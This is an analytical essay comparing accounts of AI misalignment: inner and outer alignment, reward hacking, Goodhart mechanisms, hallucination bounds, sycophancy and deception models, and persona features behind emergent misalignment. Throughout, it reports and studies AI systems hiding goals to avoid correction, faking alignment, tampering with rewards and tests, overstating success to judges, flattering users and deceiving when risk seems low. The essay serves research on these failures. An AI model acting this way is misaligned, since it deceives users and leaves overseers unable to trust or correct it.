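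### Seven kinds of misalignment

One taxonomy from an online discussion among AI safety researchers keeps the two categories but divides them into five inner and two outer kinds of failure.

| Kind | Side | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious | Inner | Partway through training, a model acquires an unwanted goal and hides it to avoid correction. |
| Perfect-correlate | Inner | The model learns something that matches the objective throughout training but not elsewhere. |
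| Gradient | Inner | The method for updating the weights has a bias that leads the model away from the objective. |
| Overfit | Inner | The model's abilities carry over to new situations, but its goals don't. |
| Underfit | Inner | The model doesn't follow the objective properly even in training. |
| Capabilities-based | Outer | Training for ability overrides training for good behaviour. |
| Volition-based | Outer | Graders make mistakes, lack time or knowledge, or don't represent the right people. |

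If this taxonomy is right, inner misalignment has more than one kind of cause. Its author expects more examples or a smaller model to help with overfit misalignment, and a larger model or longer training to help with underfit misalignment. A developer who knew only that a model was inner misaligned wouldn't know whether to make it larger or smaller.

The seven kinds aren't clearly separate either. CoinRun seems to be a case of perfect-correlate misalignment, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. It also seems to be a case of overfit misalignment, because the agent kept its skill at running and jumping but pursued the wrong goal, and training on more varied levels should help. One reader thought gradient misalignment belonged on the outer side, and the author agreed its place wasn't obvious. The author says the kinds may overlap and occur together, and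 offers no experiments that separate them.

### Better inner alignment can be worse

Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of future AI that works like a human brain, calls the pair an excellent starting point but has found a case that it handles badly. In the AI he has in mind, one part issues rewards and another learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring. The AI carries out the plans it predicts will bring the most reward. The more accurate these predictions are, the better its inner alignment.

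Suppose this AI considers secretly hacking the part that issues rewards and setting its own reward as high as possible. The plan would bring a huge reward, so if the AI predicts that reward accurately, it will find the plan very attractive. An update that raises the prediction towards its true value therefore improves inner alignment, but no designer would want it. If the prediction stays too low, the AI leaves its rewards alone but is inner misaligned by definition.

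A defender of the pair could answer that a reward is a wrong objective if it goes up when someone hacks it, so the fault is outer. That seems right, but it doesn't make the two repairs independent, because whether better inner alignment helps or harms depends on how good the objective is. One of Byrnes's readers would still rather align an AI closely with a robustly good reward and accept a low risk of hacking than let it learn goals of its own.

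Byrnes instead proposes judging each update by whether it brings the AI's evaluation of plans closer to the designer's intention. He adds that some tools don't belong to either side. For example, if researchers could read an AI's thoughts and use what they found to adjust its reward, they would connect their intention directly to its goals. The AI in this example is a hypothetical design, and he warns against assuming that it would behave like a language model.

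### Must a reward describe the goal?

Alex Turner rejects the framing more thoroughly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He argues against the strategy of writing an objective that captures what we want, training the AI on it, and making the AI care only about that objective. He thinks each step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds, so we build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. An AI that cares only about the grader's output, and not about diamonds, will favour plans that the grader overrates, and a very capable one will search hard for them. So on Turner's view, perfect inner alignment gives the AI a reason to exploit the grader's errors, and the grader has to be robust to that. He would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly.

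Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is a poor description of the trainer's goal, but it helps teach the dog to stand. By the same reasoning, a reward might produce a good model even if it looks like a poor description of what we want, or a bad model even if it looks like an accurate one.

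The insecure-code experiments fit this view. Training on the same insecure answers did less damage when users had asked for them. To predict that difference, we have to ask what the model learned from each answer in its context, rather than how well the answers represented what the researchers wanted.

Even so, Turner's argument is mainly about how to build an aligned AI, so the pair may still be useful for diagnosing failures. He accepts that rewarding an AI for winning is sensible in chess, where the rules define success exactly. The boat race is similar, since a judge can easily tell whether a boat has finished. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as saying that you can't generally look at a system and label its parts outer and inner. Christiano finds the terms most useful when the plan is to develop a good objective first and then build a system that adopts it.

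Turner doesn't offer a complete alternative, and he says he would become more pessimistic about the chisel view if it didn't lead to new, experimentally confirmed findings within about a year. Without a theory of what each reward teaches, someone could also use the chisel view to explain any result after the fact, by saying that training must have taught the model to do whatever it did.

### Different problems, different work

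Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper, still distinguishes outer from inner alignment because he thinks the two problems need different research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check.

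In late 2025, he did not think anyone had yet met the outer problem, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading their transcripts. Researchers had already met the inner problem, for example in models that pretended to share their trainers' aims and in models that became broadly misaligned after reward hacking in training. He considers these easy cases because the misbehaviour was plain to see.

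The two problems need different research. For the outer problem, Hubinger wants methods that let people judge work too complex for them to check directly, even when they have no correct answers to compare it with. For the inner problem, he wants better predictions of how training will generalise. Researchers could improve these predictions by deliberately making misaligned models and studying when the misalignment appears.

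This is a good reason to divide the research, but it doesn't establish that there are two causes. Hubinger's definitions have also moved away from the textbook cases. The boat had a wrong objective, but anyone watching could see it going in circles, so the case doesn't involve the problem of overseeing a smarter system.

His inner problem also contains three separate threats, and two years earlier he had estimated how likely each was to become catastrophic: 5 to 10% for misalignment from pretraining alone, 10 to 15% for training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20 to 25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world. He has since lowered the pretraining estimate to between 1 and 5%, because larger models have continued to behave as predictors rather than as agents with goals of their own. Reinforcement learning on long tasks still worries him most, because developers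 had so far done little of it. If evidence can make one threat less likely while leaving another as worrying as before, a developer who treats them as a single cause will miss something they need to know.

The objective is easier to investigate than the generalisation, because a developer can check whether a reward favoured a failure by comparing the scores it gave to outputs with and without that failure, as OpenAI did with the goblins. To find out what a model learned beyond the training tasks, the developer has to guess which new situations will reveal it.

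## Do failures come from what training rewards, and is that one cause or several?

Some researchers trace most failures to the objective, the part of training that developers can most easily check. In the simplest version of this view, training rewards a proxy that differs from what the developer wanted, and a capable model exploits the difference. Nearly every failure would then be outer misalignment. This explains a lot, but it is less clear that the difference between the proxy and what the developer wanted is a single cause.

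### From one gap to many failures

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the fullest version of this view in a survey of research on reward hacking. Let x be a prompt and y the model's output. Let r\*(x, y) be how good the output is by the developer's own standard, and r̃(x, y) the reward that training actually computes. They define the proxy gap as:

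Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Reward hacking happens when training makes outputs with a high r̃ more likely while r\* gets worse. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the order the developer would. This ranking matters more than the size of the gap, Δ, at a single output, because adding five points to every reward would change Δ everywhere without giving the model a reason to behave differently.

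Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. A good answer has many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, but the evaluator turns all of them into one number. Very different answers can then get the same score, for instance a valid proof and a made-up argument that looks like one. Strong optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. The third process is mutual adaptation, in which developers retrain the evaluator and the model in turn and the two end up sharing blind spots. Wang and colleagues call the combination of these three processes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis.

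Wang and colleagues derive several failures from this, starting with verbosity. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, partly because complex answers are hard to judge and length looks like thoroughness. The reward model, a network trained to predict the ratings, learns the same preference. Wang and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that answers grew longer during training, with repeated statements and empty phrases, and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Evaluators that score reasoning one step at a time also give longer steps higher scores, even when the logic is the same.

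Sycophancy arises in the same way, except that training rewards agreement instead of length. Raters like answers that confirm their views, so agreement predicts a high rating whether or not the user is right. Wang and colleagues describe tests of twelve models in which the larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed. If sycophancy came from ignorance, we would expect larger models to be less sycophantic.

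The evaluator reads a model's final answer and written reasoning but not the computation that produced them, so fabricated reasoning, a justification invented afterwards, can score as well as real reasoning. One way to tell them apart is to erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

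An agent with access to its tests or logs can change what the evaluator sees. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. Success at milder gaming made later tampering more likely, and some models tampered with their reward without being trained to do so.

The derivation from training rewards is strongest for verbosity and sycophancy, because researchers can check separately that raters prefer long or agreeable answers. If raters disliked such answers, the account would predict short or blunt ones. The derivation is weaker for fabricated reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that training will favour fabrication once it is the easier option, but they don't measure how much easier it is.

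Mutual adaptation is the hardest part to test, because Wang and colleagues list evaluator updates as both a source of reward hacking and a remedy for it. Their account can therefore explain either result, whether hacking declines after an update because the update worked or continues because the model adapted. They also make a narrower claim, that a model which generates its own rewards tends to fail without outside human judgements. This claim is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

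They also list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. But the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, so counting its behaviour as a proxy failure broadens the account only by ignoring the difference between training on a wrong reward and learning the wrong goal from a correct one.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Wang and colleagues treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, each of which suggests a different repair.

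The mildest is regressional. Suppose an answer's score U is its true quality V plus a random error, where both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Then the expected quality of an answer with score u is:

E[V | U = u] = u / 2

An answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because high scores are partly luck. The answer with the highest score still has the highest expected quality, so this mechanism causes disappointment rather than harm. If a developer averages nine independent ratings, the variance of the error falls to a ninth, and the expected quality of an answer that scores 4 rises to 3.6.

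In the extremal variant, the score tracks quality over the usual range of answers but not far outside it. Gao and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found, for example, that as training against a reward model continued, the score kept rising while true quality levelled off and then fell. Averaging more ratings of ordinary answers won't fix this, because the score is inaccurate on answers unlike the ones people rated. Stopping training earlier can help, as can penalising the model for moving too far from where it started.

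Answer length is an example of the causal variant, as the barometer was. Good answers may be longer because a careful writer has more to say, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more careful. Developers can deal with this by separating length from content in the reward, and Wang and colleagues describe a method for doing it.

The adversarial variant needs someone with an aim of their own who exploits the measure. An agent that edits a test, or writes text designed to manipulate the model grading it, resembles this but may not be an example in the original sense, because training could have reinforced an edit that happened to score well without the agent having any aim beyond that. Either way, the obvious precaution is to put the tests where the agent can't change them.

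These mechanisms can overlap. For example, a modest increase in length might improve an answer while a large one ruins it, which would make padding partly extremal and partly causal. But no single repair fixes them all. Locking the tests doesn't reduce flattery, and an agent that can edit its tests can still do so after more raters are hired.

A perfect reward would remove reward hacking, and a defender of the single cause could argue that it would remove all four. But some failures would remain even with a perfect reward. The argument also has little practical use, because nobody knows how to build a perfect reward, and aiming for one doesn't show which imperfection to fix first.

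### Where invented facts begin

In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace errors like this to two sources. Pretraining produces them, and the way developers grade models afterwards helps preserve them.

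The argument about pretraining compares producing a statement with recognising whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Suppose the training text contains no errors. Let p be the distribution of that text and p̂ the distribution the model has learned. The chance that the model produces an error, written err, is then p̂(E).

Now use the same model to classify statements. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be how often these labels are wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then:

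err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements the classifier labels valid. It measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives those statements and their share of the training text.

The classifier's two kinds of mistake explain why this holds. One is accepting an error, which happens only when the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts many errors, the model therefore also generates many.

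It may also reject valid text. If it rejects a large share of the training text and the model is well calibrated, the model must put about that much probability on rejected statements. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each half of the test has a weight of only one half in err_iiv.

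For a model answering prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. A birthday question with a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, the model must give a wrong date at least 37% of the time.

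Calibration matters just as much. Suppose the training text gives the date in 90% of its answers and "I don't know" in the other 10%, but a model always says "I don't know" and so never makes an error. As a classifier it rejects every correct date, so err_iiv is 0.45, but its calibration error δ is 0.9, which puts the lower bound on its error rate just below zero. The result therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

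Pretraining, however, tends to produce calibrated models. If a model put too much or too little probability on the statements in A, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its loss, so training tends to correct them. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Birthdays are also hard to learn because they follow no pattern. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

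err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once, N is the number of examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections can be large. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, a million birthday examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee about 18%.

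Rare facts aren't the only source of these errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is one. Such models process tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to problems that no computer can solve quickly, prompts unlike the training text, and falsehoods copied from that text. More data on rare birthdays wouldn't fix any of these errors, and removing falsehoods from the training text wouldn't help a model count letters.

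These errors don't require a flawed proxy. If the training text is error-free, the model with the lowest possible pretraining loss matches it exactly and makes no errors. So the objective doesn't favour a false birthday over a true one. An actual model gives false birthdays because it hasn't seen enough data to distinguish them from true ones, and its training doesn't lead it to stay silent when it can't.

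### Why models keep guessing

The second source fits the proxy account much better. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore always gives a higher average score, even when the chance of being right is only 1 in 365.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

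p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

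(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above two-thirds.)

They then checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will beat an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Adding a separate test for hallucination won't change that, because a developer who improves a model's score on the new test will lower its scores on the others. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with the habit of starting answers with "Certainly", which developers can fix with one test because no other score depends on it. ChatGPT's goblins seem to have been more like the "Certainly" habit, since removing them probably wouldn't have lowered scores on tests of ability.

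Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as saying "I don't know."

This argument identifies the behaviour that scores best, but it isn't an experiment on training. A benchmark affects a model's weights only if developers train on tasks with the same scoring, or choose between versions of the model by their results. Kalai and colleagues don't report a comparison between a model trained with penalties and one trained without, which would show how much the scoring contributes.

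The two sources pass the test of separate change. A developer could add more text about rare facts without changing the grading, or penalize guessing without teaching the model any new facts. The sources also interact, since a penalty for guessing matters only when the model doesn't know the answer. One symptom, such as a confident false date, can therefore have two causes, only one of which is a bad proxy.

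Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, describe Kalai's account of hallucination and two others as complementary. One of the others is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often models will fail on questions people ask, and it conflicts with the always-abstaining model only if declining to answer counts as a hallucination. The other account attributes hallucination to training on human approval, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. If a user insists on a wrong date and the model accepts it, training on human approval explains the error better than the rarity of the fact does.

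### A different failure for each loss function

If rewards for approval and rewards for passing tests produce different failures, perhaps we should sort failures by training signal. One AI safety researcher proposed this in 2026, pairing each of four loss functions with a kind of misalignment.

| Training signal | Expected failure | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | The vices that people show or describe in writing | Bing's chatbot in 2023 and the insecure-code models |
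| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| An automatic checker | Satisfying the checker by any available means | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Approval from another model | Misleading the judge when a task is too hard for it to assess | Opus models that overstated their success |

Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became defensive, picked fights with users and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. According to the proposal, it was trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so its faults were ones people had written about.

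The last two rows differ because an automatic checker can't take the developer's intent into account. If its test accepts a hard-coded answer, that answer is rewarded. A language model acting as a judge reads the instructions and can usually infer what the developer meant, so obvious rule-bending should earn less reward. On a very hard task, though, the judge may fail to follow what happened, and a convincing report may then score better than an honest one. This fits Redwood Research's observation that Opus 4.6 cheated most on very hard tasks with no clean automatic grader.

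The proposal also predicts that increasing the share of one signal in training will produce more of the corresponding failure, and that a model trained with both automatic checkers and model judges will behave differently depending on which it seems to be facing. Someone could test both predictions by training copies of one model with different mixtures of signals. So far the support comes from well-known cases, and the author relied on other people's reports of how models behave.

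Some of those cases fit more than one row. The Hugging Face attack fits the third row because the agents were interested in an automatic scorer, but their falsified records belong in the fourth. One reader argued that the agents' messages to each other acted as a shared memory that helped turn many attempts at individual tasks into a longer campaign. If so, both the training signal and a feature of the system contributed to the attack.

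Other readers questioned the rows. One pointed out that imitation may explain why a chatbot can show human vices, but not why Sydney showed so many more of them than other models of its time. Another thought the row for human approval combined several problems, because raters give a single verdict on warmth, honesty, safety and tone. A third asked where to put distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. The copy might inherit faults caused by a reward it was never trained on.

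There is also stronger evidence against pairing each failure with one signal. Broad misalignment came from imitation in the insecure-code models, as the first row shows, but from reinforcement learning in o3-mini. Verbosity also fits more than one row. Wang and colleagues report it with reward models trained on human preferences, with methods that learn directly from those preferences, and with evaluators that score separate steps of reasoning.

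One commenter reduced the table's four rows to two causes. Imitation fails when a model generalises badly from its examples, and the other three signals fail when the model exploits a grader. Another commenter saw only one cause, the difference between any measure we train on and what we want. These counts can all be reasonable, because they group the same training signals at different levels of detail. But the four rows are more useful to a developer choosing a repair, because no single change would correct all four signals. The developer can correct a faulty test without changing the human ratings, or give a model judge better information without changing the tests.

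A failure may also not belong to just one row, because it can spread. Cheating on automatic tests can lead to wider misbehaviour, and when it does, repairing one training signal might help with failures that seem to come from another.

### A mistaken model of the world

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, look for the common cause in the AI's model of the world instead of the reward. They treat an AI as an agent that learns how the world responds to its actions, then does whatever seems best given what it has learned. If it can represent the world only in an oversimplified way, it may keep behaving badly even when honesty would earn more reward.

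In their account of sycophancy, the agent either agrees with the user or answers honestly. Let p_S be the true probability that raters approve of the sycophantic answer, and p_H the probability that they approve of the honest one. An agent that understood this would be honest whenever p_H was greater than p_S. But the agent in the model assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. It has a single number θ for how often agreement succeeds, and takes 1 − θ to be how often honesty does. If it gives the sycophantic answer a share π of the time, the θ that best fits its experience is:

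θ\* = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

It chooses sycophancy if θ\* is above 0.5 and honesty if it is below.

Suppose raters approve of 90% of honest answers and 70% of sycophantic ones. Let θ\* be the agent's learned estimate of how often flattery succeeds. An agent that is always honest learns θ\* = 0.1 and stays honest. An agent that always flatters learns θ\* = 0.7 and keeps flattering, because it infers from its own success rate that honesty would succeed only 30% of the time. It never tries honesty, so it doesn't learn that the actual rate is 90%. The agent switches between the two behaviors at π = 2/3, where π is the share of its answers that flatter, so its final behavior depends on its initial behavior.

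If raters dislike both answers, the agent can't settle on honesty or flattery, and Xu and colleagues predict that it will go back and forth. For example, when p_H is 0.4 and p_S is 0.2, always being honest gives θ\* = 0.6, which makes flattery look better, while always flattering gives θ\* = 0.2, which makes honesty look better. Sycophancy is ruled out only when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. This region covers a quarter of the square of possible probability pairs, whereas an agent with a correct model would be honest in half of the square.

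For hallucination, they keep the equations and change the labels, replacing flattery with fluent falsehood and honesty with accuracy. They acknowledge that this adds no new theorem. The reduction is real if models treat fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale, as the theory assumes they treat agreement and honesty, but using the same equations for both failures doesn't show that they do.

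Deception needs a different model. The agent gets 10 points for being honest, 100 for deceiving someone successfully and −100 for being caught. Deception is worth the risk only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45, because (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent's estimate of this chance must fall within a certain range. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent always deceives, however often it gets caught, and if the whole range is above 0.45, it never does. If the range includes values both below and above 0.45, honesty can last, but so can a belief that would justify deception, because an agent that never deceives anyone never learns the real risk.

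This weakens the claim that mistaken beliefs are the common cause. The two models share a general method more than a specific fault. In the last case, the true risk may lie within the range, so the agent's model of the world need not be wrong. Xu and colleagues say that when deception isn't worth the risk, their result holds whether or not the true risk is within the range. A mistaken belief can even make the agent safer, because an agent that greatly overestimates the risk stays honest when deception would be worth it.

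The theory rules out more when the beliefs are fixed before the behaviour is observed. With the one-scale belief fixed in advance, it makes definite predictions about sycophancy. Flattery shouldn't last where raters approve of most honest answers and few flattering ones, and the agent's behaviour shouldn't settle where they reject most answers of both kinds. Where raters approve of most answers of both kinds, the theory allows either flattery or honesty. For deception, a theorist who picks the range of beliefs after seeing the behaviour can explain any result, which invites the usual objection that the theory is empty. To answer that objection, the theory needs an independent way to find out what a trained model is able to believe.

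Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show that failures come from what training rewards, because they involved no training. They ran six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in a repeated game where the rewards for honesty and sycophancy varied. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model could see its ten most recent results. The models mostly chose honesty in the quarter of reward settings where the theory requires it, and they switched between honesty and sycophancy most often when both usually failed.

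This matches the prediction, but it could also come from a much simpler rule of repeating whatever just worked and switching after a failure. An agent following that rule would switch often when both answers usually fail, without believing anything about how honesty and agreement are related. A better test would let the models see how raters respond to both answers. If they still got stuck on flattery, the simple rule wouldn't explain it.

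In the deception experiment, the researchers used system prompts to tell the models what to believe about the risk of being caught. Overconfident models kept deceiving even when they were almost certain to be caught, and pessimistic ones stayed honest even when the risk was zero. Instructions about risk can therefore outweigh the evidence in a conversation, but the experiment doesn't show that training gives models such fixed beliefs, or that these beliefs cause deception outside the game.

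*Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* (Phan, 2026) proposes another single cause for sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking, and states more explicitly what would count against it. Phan, an independent researcher, suggests that a model facing uncertainty commits to a confident opening and then treats its own words as evidence. For example, a sentence that begins "The study was published in 2019 and found" already assumes that the study exists, and every further word makes that assumption harder to withdraw.

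Researchers could measure whether, as the theory predicts, a model that has committed itself becomes more certain about each next word while its answers to the same question still differ in meaning between attempts. The three different birthdays fit the second part of this prediction, but fabricated facts are the easy case for the theory. It is harder to see how an agent that knowingly edits a test is resolving uncertainty. Phan gives twelve predictions with conditions that would falsify them, and says the core ones remain untested. If Phan is right that later training makes the commitment much harder to undo, a model that has only been pretrained should be better at abandoning a false answer halfway through. Testing this would help to distinguish the theory from Kalai's account of pretraining.

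## How much is explained by the character a model has learned to play?

Rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them. It is less obvious why the same model would then sabotage safety research or talk about dominating the world, which nobody rewarded. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) proposes that this happens because a language model enacts a character, or persona, and training on one kind of bad behaviour changes that character. If so, different failures could share a cause even when no single reward encouraged them all.

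### Many characters, one assistant

To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a network has to keep track of what the people in it believe and want. Suppose Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict the reference he writes, the network needs some grasp of his ambition as well as of grammar. In pretraining, the network therefore learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction.

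A developer can get a basic assistant out of this network without further training by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Anthropic's central claim is that the network still does much the same thing after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On this view, later training makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful by selecting and refining a character from roughly the range learned in pretraining.

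The character is distinct from the network that plays it. We can call the Assistant malicious without claiming that the network wants anything, just as we can discuss Hamlet's motives without supposing that the printed page has any.

Each training example is evidence about the Assistant. An example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and makes characters who would have given that answer more probable. If the prompt alone reveals nothing about the character, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a character h:

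P(h | x, y) = P(y | x, h) · P(h) / Σ P(y | x, h′) · P(h′)

Here P(h) is the probability of the character before the example, and the sum runs over every possible character h′. Training adjusts weights and doesn't carry out this calculation, so the formula at best approximates the result of training.

### Why bad examples spread and permission limits the damage

Suppose there is a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful character leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one insecure answer that nobody asked for, the probability of malice is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is 96%. Malicious characters also give cruel advice about marriage and politics, so such advice becomes more probable, even though no training example mentioned either subject. This is how the theory explains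 the insecure-code experiment.

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time. The answer no longer distinguishes them, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Anthropic compares the difference between the two cases to that between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

The theory also covers harmless changes. In one experiment, a model learned to use archaic names for birds. People who used those names tended to live in the nineteenth century, and the model began to answer other questions as if it were still that century. For example, it gave the number of American states as 38.

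The theory also applies to ordinary training. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to say either that it has no system prompt or that it can't disclose the prompt. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on that answer will make the model more willing to lie about other things.

But the theory doesn't supply the probabilities. Suppose a careless character also starts at 1% and leaves holes half the time. The insecure code then raises the probability of carelessness as much as that of malice, so the theory alone doesn't predict which will spread. We also can't take the arithmetic literally. At these rates, 6,000 examples would leave no doubt that the Assistant was malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the test questions only 20% of the time. A malicious character might not give a misaligned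 answer every time, but the formula doesn't predict how often it will.

### Looking for characters inside a model

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking which characters become more active during training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than cartoonish ones. Like Betley and colleagues' base model, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned.

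The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a very large set. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text because they suspected that the relevant features had formed during pretraining. They then compared the models' activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

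The strongest of the ten is a feature OpenAI calls the "toxic persona". In internet text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or the villain of a story. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. OpenAI reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

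These interventions fit the theory's claim that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned, but the legal model shows that this one feature isn't the whole mechanism.

Further fine-tuning quickly reversed the misalignment even when the good examples were unrelated to the bad data, as we would expect if training had changed a general character and new evidence changed it back. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such changes were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Recovery had at first appeared almost immediate, but after the researchers controlled for these properties without changing the data's meaning, models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The speed of the reversal is therefore weak evidence about characters.

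Bad training also suppresses the good character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the features whose activity fell most after such training. Several were related to explanations and advice. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

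Adding a toxic feature can make a normal model misbehave, but removing a helpful feature often has only a limited effect. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as drivers of misbehavior and the helpful ones as protection against it. So one change in training, such as adding bad advice, can work through at least two mechanisms, and a developer can intervene on either.

### More than one villain

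The pattern also appears outside GPT-4o. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature related to jailbreaks raised the rate to 62%, well above any rate produced by fine-tuning.

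Vetter and colleagues used feature descriptions to select about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment. As a control, they steered three of the models with randomly chosen features that had also become more active. The highest misalignment rate without too much incoherence averaged 0.2% or less for the random features, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features selected by description. So steering with just any feature doesn't make a model malicious.

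There is also more than one malicious character. In Gemma 2, one feature led the model to declare itself ruler of the world, another to lay down rules about gender, and a third to write speeches calling for mass mobilisation. "Misaligned persona" may be a useful name for the group, but a developer who suppressed one of these features could leave the others in place. Even the features that were best at causing misalignment weren't always good at removing it.

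The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

A defender of the persona selection model can reasonably reply that an answer in the Assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. But Vetter and colleagues' results could also be explained by something in the phrasing of model-written text. Putting the original human sentences into the Assistant's answers would help to separate the two explanations.

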